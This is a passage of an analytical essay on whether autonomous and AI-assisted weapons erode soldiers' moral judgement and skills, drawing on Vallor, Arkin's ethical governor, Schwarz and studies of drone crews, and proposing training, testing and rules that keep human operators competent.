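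The first three premises are empirical, and Vallor supports them with examples and reasoning rather than measurements. She accepts that whether a technology de-skills people depends on how they use it. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, similarly predicts that autonomous weapons will cause slackness and, over a longer period, the loss of military ethics.

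Vallor also argues that the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions than soldiers, which is a claim about value that no experiment could settle. People regret losing a craft even when factory goods are just as good, and she thinks moral skill is worth far more than craft skill.

One of her examples is weaker evidence of de-skilling than it seems. A supervisor with a fraction of a second to veto an attack has no time to use good judgement, so the supervisor's skill may be intact even though the job has changed.

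The premise that other activities cannot replace the practice is also uncertain. Vallor doubts that simulators are as rich or morally serious as real situations, which is plausible but untested. How much practice soldiers lose also depends on how far automation spreads, because those who still search houses and guard prisoners make moral decisions every day.

### Where Hugh Thompson learned to judge

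Hovd challenges the premise about real situations with an example that Vallor has also used. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers.

Hovd asks where Thompson learned to act as he did. Thompson grew up in a disciplined family that denounced racism in the American South, joined the Boy Scouts and was active in his church. If people develop much of their moral skill in civilian life, an officer who supervises weapons from a distance can have that skill too. Hovd adds that if only war could teach people to judge war, civilians would have no sound basis for overseeing an army.

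Thompson's example shows that soldiers can learn moral judgement outside combat. But he was exceptional for his courage, since nobody needs military experience to recognise the murder of children. An officer deciding whether destroying an ammunition store justifies the likely deaths of three people next door also has to know how far fragments fly and how much to trust an informant, which a good upbringing does not teach. Vallor's argument is most convincing for judgements like this, which combine moral sense with military knowledge.

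### Schwarz on learning to think like the machine

Schwarz thinks an operator who approves hundreds of attacks may be practising the wrong way of thinking. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the 1950s that people feel inferior to the machines they make, because engineers can repair and improve a machine while people are stuck with the limits they were born with. Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame" and thought it led people to judge themselves by the machines' standards. He called decision-making computers "electronic conscience automatons" because people could hand them a hard choice and feel relieved of it. Schwarz combines this with Wiener's warning about machines too fast for people to correct.

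On her account, a targeting system can use only what its designers can turn into data. Its operators see categories and probabilities on a screen designed to prompt action, and they have little time. They gradually adopt the system's standards of speed and efficiency, and come to ask whether a man meets the criteria instead of whether to attack him.

Schwarz sees the same habit in the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players chose whom a self-driving car should kill when a crash was unavoidable, and the game collected almost 40 million decisions. The researchers presented the results as a survey of preferences and did not say that the majority was right. Schwarz accepts this, but worries that engineers will treat such a survey as the answer to a moral question.

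Whether military operators change in this way is an empirical question. Her evidence about screens comes largely from commercial software and video games, and she notes that researchers have done too little work on military screens. Calculation can also be part of good moral judgement, since an officer who cares about civilians will want to know how many an attack is likely to kill. The danger she describes begins when the officer decides on that number alone.

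### Arkin's ethical governor

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear. Its designers can also prevent it from distorting new information to fit earlier assumptions, a mistake the crew of the Vincennes made. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

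Arkin takes his evidence about soldiers from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

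These figures are also a problem for Vallor's view, because troops with more combat experience behaved worse. She could reply that practice teaches people only if someone sets an example and corrects them. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear they must not mistreat noncombatants. *A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury, the lasting damage that killing in combat can do to the person who kills, as a deterioration of character, and considers whether autonomous weapons could reduce the risk. Real situations can therefore weaken moral judgement as well as build it.

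Arkin's solution was software called an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. The robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, and at least one rule requires the attack

Here λ is the software's certainty about what the target is, and τ is a threshold that people set before the mission. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack passes, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least other damage. If that damage is still too great for the target's importance, the governor cancels the attack.

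Suppose the software is 96 per cent certain that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, the threshold is 95 per cent and the rules require the robot to destroy launchers. The robot may not fire while the launcher is parked beside a museum, because attacks near cultural property are banned, but it may fire once the launcher drives into open country. If the certainty figures are accurate, no more than about one target in 20 should be a mistake. If they are inflated, the error rate could be higher, and the governor has no way to detect the inflation.

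In a version with a human operator, a screen shows whether the governor has granted permission and, on request, the reasons. Two operators acting together can override a refusal. Schwarz objects that this reduces ethics to rules that a programmer can write down, and makes ethics look like an obstacle to an attack. She points out that the governor would not detect that the system had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that someone had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high.

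The prototype had an instruction to spare enemies who had surrendered, but it worked only if the sensors recognised the surrender. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. This gap is large. Renic and Schwarz cite a finding that close to half the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan happened because people misidentified the civilians. Better sensors might have prevented many of those casualties, but the governor alone would have prevented few because it relies on the identification it receives.

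An automated system might not have spared the girl with the goats either. If the mission's rules required attacks on enemy spotters, someone would have had to think of exempting children beforehand, whereas the snipers spared her without needing such a rule.

A device that blocks some unlawful attacks could be useful without understanding why they are wrong, though Schwarz is right that passing such a test does not make an attack ethical. Designers could fit one to a weapon that a person aims and fires, with software that could block an attack but never propose one. The operator might then become less careful, and an experiment on automation bias could test this. There is no combat record. Arkin's team built its prototype in a simulator with a $300,000 US Army grant, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use it.

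### Atrocities that needed no software

Soldiers committed atrocities long before anyone automated a weapon. Arkin cites a 1975 study of Vietnam in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or taken part in the murder of noncombatants, compared with 8 per cent of those who had seen only light combat.

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear cause many crimes in war, but argue that removing emotion would not prevent the cold, methodical killing that organisations have also carried out. To explain how such killing happens, they use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people feel that a superior has already settled the moral question. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so nobody has to face the whole. Dehumanisation turns the victims into a category to which ordinary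 moral rules no longer seem to apply.

Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators would treat the software as an authority because of its apparent expertise, each would handle one step, and targets would appear to them as patterns in data. Renic and Schwarz do not claim that such weapons are morally equivalent to the Nazi camps or the other mass killings they discuss.

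In Vietnam, the American demand for high body counts encouraged troops to treat almost anyone in peasant clothes as an enemy. Wayne Smith, an army medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death". Commanders produced it with quotas and paperwork, so the history is a good argument against the idea that calm killers are safer, but it does not show that automation adds to the danger. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar campaigns with more and less automation, which Renic and Schwarz do not attempt.

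Their most recent example is the American drone programme, in which people still flew the aircraft and chose the targets. The government first justified the strikes as attacks on senior terrorists, but standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

### When the institution changes and its people do not

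Hovd uses the drone programme to explain how moral de-skilling could happen without anyone's character getting worse. He compares it to a change in the rules of basketball. In 1951 and again in 1964, the American professional league widened the area near the basket to curb its tallest stars. A player who had dominated under the old rules could become less effective without losing any ability.

Drones let governments carry out more air strikes because each one involved less money, fewer crews and less political risk. Each strike might look proportionate by itself, but people who live for years beneath armed drones suffer a harm that no single strike accounts for. An operator who sees one target at a time is badly placed to judge that harm. Hovd therefore expects moral de-skilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

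This is closer to a redesigned job than to a lost skill. Extra ethics training for drone crews would do little about it, because the missing judgement concerns the number of strikes and their combined effect. Hovd offers one case and no measurements, but his account suggests that an investigator could check whether anyone who approves strikes also receives regular information about their effect on the population and has the power to reduce the number of strikes.

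### Whether delegation leaves more room for judgement

Automation might also improve moral judgement by taking over other work. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. They imagine a meter that reads 100 when a commander is fresh and 0 when she can no longer decide reliably.

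Suppose she has 100 points for the day and faces 30 decisions that use 5 points each, or 150 in total. If she lets an automatic system handle the 10 decisions about incoming missiles, the other 20 use exactly 100. She can then give proper thought to an attack on a town, a decision she might otherwise have faced exhausted.

Wood and Rebera answer the worry about de-skilling by telling commanders to delegate only when they would otherwise run out of judgement. A commander who follows this advice stays in practice, but ends the day with little judgement left for a surprise attack that night. She must also know how tired she is, and people can be poor judges of their own condition. Gillen's pilots, for example, were overconfident about their flying. Wood and Rebera also admit that commanders who always delegate the same task first will lose that skill, and that there is no sure way to prevent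 this.

The meter only illustrates the argument, which includes no measurements of how judgement runs down. Even if the argument is right, an army may not spend the time automation saves on moral questions. When Maven made targeting faster, Army leaders hoped to use the extra speed to decide on 1,000 targets an hour. A headquarters that kept the number of targets the same could give each one far more thought.

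### What drone crews can and cannot show

Drone crews have killed from a distance for more than 20 years, so they seem the obvious people to study. Arkin feared that operators in Nevada attacking people in Afghanistan and Iraq would practise "numbed killing". Renic and Schwarz cite numerous accounts of crews who instead felt close to the people they watched and suffered psychological strain. They conclude that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers.

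In 2013 the military health researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared US Air Force drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft. After allowing for differences such as age and past deployments, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses. This is evidence against the idea that drone pilots are unusually troubled, but it is weak evidence about their moral judgement, because a calm operator may be callous or may have good reason to think the attack was right. Drone pilots also fly and aim by hand for much of their work, so comparing them with other pilots tests the effect of distance more than the effect of automation.

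A year-long trial like the one that would suit the Air Force's planners could also have weapon operators work through realistic moral cases with the software switched off. Researchers could score whether the operators noticed a child near the target or a man trying to surrender, because those facts are either in the picture or not. The final decision would be harder to score, because two careful officers may see the same child and the same rocket launcher and disagree about whether to wait, and no data will show which of them has the better moral judgement.

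*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether de-skilling is a suitable concept for moral judgement in war, and criticises writers who treat "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same thing. If moral judgement consists of several abilities, such as noticing, weighing and having the courage to refuse, automation might weaken one without affecting the others.

### The moral crumple zone

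The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different problem, misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Schwarz applies the term to the operator of Arkin's governor, who must take responsibility within seconds for an attack she knows little about.

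The Patriot shootdowns show that operators can be blamed for accidents involving automated weapons, but are not always. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director, but Central Command saw no need for discipline. The director also had some control over what happened, having given the order that set off the launch. Even when the facts about an operator's time, information and authority are established, how much blame she deserves is still a moral question.

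An operator can end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failures of an automated system she had little control over, without having lost any of her skills. But the prospect of blame may affect how she uses those skills. If her superiors would punish her for wrongly overruling the software but not for wrongly following it, her safest course is to approve whatever it recommends, and she then gets no practice at refusing.

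## Keeping operators able to take over: practice, design and rules

Crews can practise refusing bad recommendations only if their exercises include some. In a training guide for air defence commanders, Hawley and Mares say fixed drills produce routine expertise, which is enough when everything on the screen is what it appears to be. A crew with adaptive expertise can also notice when something is wrong and work out what to do.

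### Training for unfamiliar cases

Hawley and Mares start from a theory that experts under time pressure notice cues, recognise a pattern from earlier experience, recall what worked then and run through it mentally before acting. An officer who has seen only textbook raids has few patterns to recognise. Their guide therefore recommends training crews on ordinary air battles until they are competent, then giving them confusing ones with faults they haven't been warned about. After each exercise, an instructor explains why a decision was right or wrong.

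This takes skilled instructors and a steady supply of new material. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. A unit that trains once a week would need about 17 new scenarios a year.

Surprises in training can also become routine drills. If instructors add the false missile tracks of 2003 to the course, crews may learn to spot that fault and no other. But too many faults may teach them to distrust a system that is usually right. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend telling crews where and why the automation is unreliable, so that they know when to doubt it. They cite research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if warned in this way, but are not sure that even well-prepared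 operators could make such distinctions in battle.

Most of the support for this approach comes from general research on learning and from more than ten years of US Navy research after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Neither Army report compares crews trained this way with crews trained by drill, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Simulators

A simulator can show a crew failures it may never meet in service, but only if somebody has thought of them. Hawley and colleagues add that engineers may not know how a system would behave during a fault they can predict but have never seen. Patriot units in different countries did not tell one another about false tracks before the 2003 shootdowns, so a simulator's programmers might not have known to include them.

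Predictable exercises are another weakness. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes a NASA study that gave pilots some abnormal events scripted as they often are in airline training, and others that came less predictably, as they would in a real flight. The study found that what pilots learn from scripted events may not carry over well to real ones.

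Simulators can also let beginners learn the unaided task first. Real equipment may not allow this, because some automated systems do either the whole job or none of it. Airbus chose this order for its A350 pilots, who fly by hand in their first simulator session and start using the automation later. That should help them form manual skills, although the audit gives no results for pilots trained this way.

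### Scheduled work without the aid

In Volz and Dorneich's experiment, the people who kept practising by hand lost the least planning skill. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, recommends "AI-off" drills for military leaders. It also recommends that leaders draw up their own plans to compare with the software's, and practise overriding it. The article reports no trial of these drills.

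Australian gunners already get some unaided practice in their normal work. A computer calculates how to aim the guns, but before firing, soldiers must check the result by hand against maps and marked safety areas. The check can catch a computer error, and it keeps the soldiers used to reading a map for danger. It may do less to maintain their skill at calculating the aim from scratch.

Gunners can usually spare the time to check the computer's answer by hand, but a ship's crew with four seconds to judge each missile would have to practise with the aid off in exercises. Working by hand also slows a staff down, so it may be the first thing a busy headquarters drops. Even if the staff keep doing the manual check, it can become a formality when people see the computer's answer before working out their own.

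### Longer assignments

Hawley and Mares use the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that an American officer could qualify to run a Patriot battery's air battle in about eight months. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, and American controllers who direct airliners between airports needed 28 to 40.

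These figures show that another army found the time to prepare people for the same weapon. They measure training time rather than error rates, so they are not evidence that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

Longer postings would also give the US Army more competent work from the soldiers it trains. A soldier who takes two years to become competent gives the unit one year of competent work in a three-year posting and three years in a five-year posting. The Army would have to transfer soldiers less often and change career paths that depend on transfers. The extra years would be of little use if soldiers spent them on quiet watches without practice.

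Training in crew coordination may help where people move too often to form stable crews. It teaches them to share information, divide the work and back one another up. Hawley and Mares cite US Army aviation research in which this training worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. But coordination training cannot supply knowledge of the radar that the crew lacks.

### Adaptive automation

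Under adaptive automation, the computer takes over a task or hands it back as conditions change. In principle, it could return tasks at regular intervals to keep operators in practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, present adaptive automation as a way to avoid loss of skill and situation awareness, but the experiment they describe tested only situation awareness.

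Participants in a simulated reconnaissance mission identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. One group did everything by hand. In another, software took over target identification at a set point. In the adaptive group, it did so only for people who were noticing fewer than half of the changes.

Both automated groups then noticed more changes than the manual group and reported a lower workload. The adaptive group noticed the most changes and also did better on questions about the threat from enemy units. This is good evidence that well-timed help can free an overloaded operator's attention.

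The paper provides little evidence about keeping skills, because nobody retested the participants without the software after a period of using it. The trigger might even make de-skilling worse. The computer takes work away from people who are struggling, so those who most need practice at identifying targets could get the least. To preserve skill, a system would have to return the task when the operator had time for it, and the paper includes no experiment on this.

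A system that changes operators' jobs without warning may also confuse them. They could decide themselves when to use the automation, but that adds to their workload. Measuring their performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too slow for a missile raid.

Designers can instead leave the choice of target to the operator and automate more of the work that comes before it. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets. Everyone saw a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, and some also received a ranking or a single recommendation. People who received recommendations did better when these were right, but their accuracy fell drastically when they were wrong, which did not happen to people who had only the facts. Leaving the choice to the operator works only if the software still shows the underlying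 data.

### Practice minimums in other fields

Nuclear reactor operators, like missile crews, spend long periods watching a system that rarely fails. The *Licenses* rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a shift if the operator holds a licensed position and carries out its duties, so the minimum measures time in the job rather than skill.

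The annual operating test comes closer to measuring skill. Operators must also practise a list of events, on a simulator if necessary. They rehearse a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction every two years.

Airline pilots have a lower minimum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The airline rule does not explicitly require the pilot to fly by hand, but the Code's *Pilot qualifications* rule for smaller commuter and charter operators requires the captain to be the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

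A minimum practice requirement helps only with the task it covers. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had presumably made their three required landings, but most of them struggled to navigate without the flight computer.

### Manual flying that nobody counted

In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Inspector General's auditors reported that the agency had not checked whether they did. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

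The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long trainees should fly by hand. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making errors while being graded. A pilot could therefore pass without showing much manual skill.

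An FAA rule that took effect in 2019 requires airlines to train and evaluate pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals. For ordinary flights, the FAA still relies on non-binding guidance. *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying.

An army could repeat the mistake by ordering units to hold drills with the AI switched off without recording who took part, what they did unaided and how well they did it.

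### A test for a weapon crew

Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified cases and measuring how many people catch without their usual aid. For an air defence crew, such a test might look like this, with illustrative figures:

- **Task:** decide within 30 seconds whether each track is an incoming missile or a friendly aircraft.
- **Aid removed:** hide the software's label and recommendation, but leave the radar data, identification signals and radio.
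- **Pass mark:** recognise at least 90 per cent of the friendly aircraft, and mistake no more than 5 per cent of the missiles for friendly aircraft.
- **Cases:** 100 friendly aircraft and 400 missiles, all new to the crew.
- **Retest:** every three months.

The test includes so many missiles because of the limit on false alarms. If a crew wrongly spares 5 missiles out of 100, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. With 20 out of 400, the range narrows to between 3 and 8 per cent. The 500 cases would take just over four hours, so the unit should spread them over several days so that tiredness isn't mistaken for lack of skill.

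The retest interval depends on how quickly skill fades. Suppose a crew recognises 97 per cent of friendly aircraft when it qualifies, then loses 10 per cent of its skill each month without practice. If false alarms are held at 5 per cent, Gan and Gan's formula gives a recognition rate of about 92 per cent after three months and 89 per cent after four. A crew that started at exactly 90 per cent would fall to about 87 per cent in the first month, so crews need to qualify well above the pass mark.

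One test cannot detect such small changes. A score of 90 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of 83 to 94 per cent. The test would reveal a large loss in a single crew, but the army would have to combine results from many crews to see a slow decline.

The unit should also test the crew with the software on, and score the software by itself. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of the d′ scores add up if the crew and the software contribute independent information. A crew that just reaches the pass mark has a d′ of 2.93. With software that scores 3, it should reach

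√(2.93² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

If the crew and software together score only 3.1, the crew adds very little. It may be deferring to the software, or both may be relying on the same evidence.

A crew that failed would need to come off duty and practise under supervision, as reactor operators do after a lapse. Hawley and colleagues report that Israeli Patriot operators took periodic hands-on exams and automatically lost their alert status if they failed. An army that adopts this rule needs enough trained crews to replace those who fail, or commanders will be tempted to lower the pass mark.

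### When to remove the human task

If an operator cannot reach a useful standard in the time available, it may be safer to design the task out than to keep a nominal supervisor. A supervisor who can veto shots reduces the expected harm only when

p × c × F > (1 − p) × b × H

Here p is the share of the system's decisions to fire that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the supervisor catches, and b is the share of correct shots she blocks. As before, F is the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and H is the harm of letting a missile hit.

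Suppose the system makes 100,000 decisions to fire and 100 are wrong. A poorly prepared supervisor catches 20 of the errors but blocks 1 per cent of the correct shots, or 999. She is worth having only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least 50 times as bad as being hit by a missile. For a competent supervisor who catches 90 errors and blocks the same number of correct shots, the minimum falls to about 11 times as bad.

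Having a nominal supervisor can also lead engineers to accept a less reliable system because they expect her to catch its errors, as Patriot's designers did. The formula leaves out this effect.

Removing the supervisor makes most sense when a weapon defends against a narrow class of objects, the area is clear of friendly aircraft, and nobody would have time to judge each shot. Close-in naval guns such as Phalanx already find and shoot at incoming missiles within limits that people set beforehand. The Australian article accepts such defences but insists that a human make any decision to attack people.

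Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good check, can safely delay or suspend the work, or can bring in experts soon enough. A headquarters whose targeting software fails can often postpone a strike instead of having someone take over at once, though it still needs people who can judge the strike when the software works. A ship under missile attack cannot postpone its defence, so it needs backup equipment or a crew that can take over.

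Even when no operator supervises each shot, an officer has to decide when to switch the defence on. She needs to know which friendly aircraft the system might misidentify as missiles and whether any are due back, so the army has to train and test her on that decision.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 still appears to require that operators complete certified training, but not that they pass a test with the automation off.

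ARI bases the five-second minimum it proposed to Congress on research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their picture keeps improving until about seven. ARI also wants developers to document their AI systems' reliability and known failures before they can win a contract. It acknowledges that operators need training as well as time, but neither recommendation would require them to pass a test.

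The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it does not cover military systems, and Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

In November 2026, governments extended the UN talks by two years. The talks have not yet produced a requirement for a human supervisor, or for that supervisor to be competent. If negotiators restore the deleted provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets, they will still have to decide how a state should prove that this person can recognise a wrong target.
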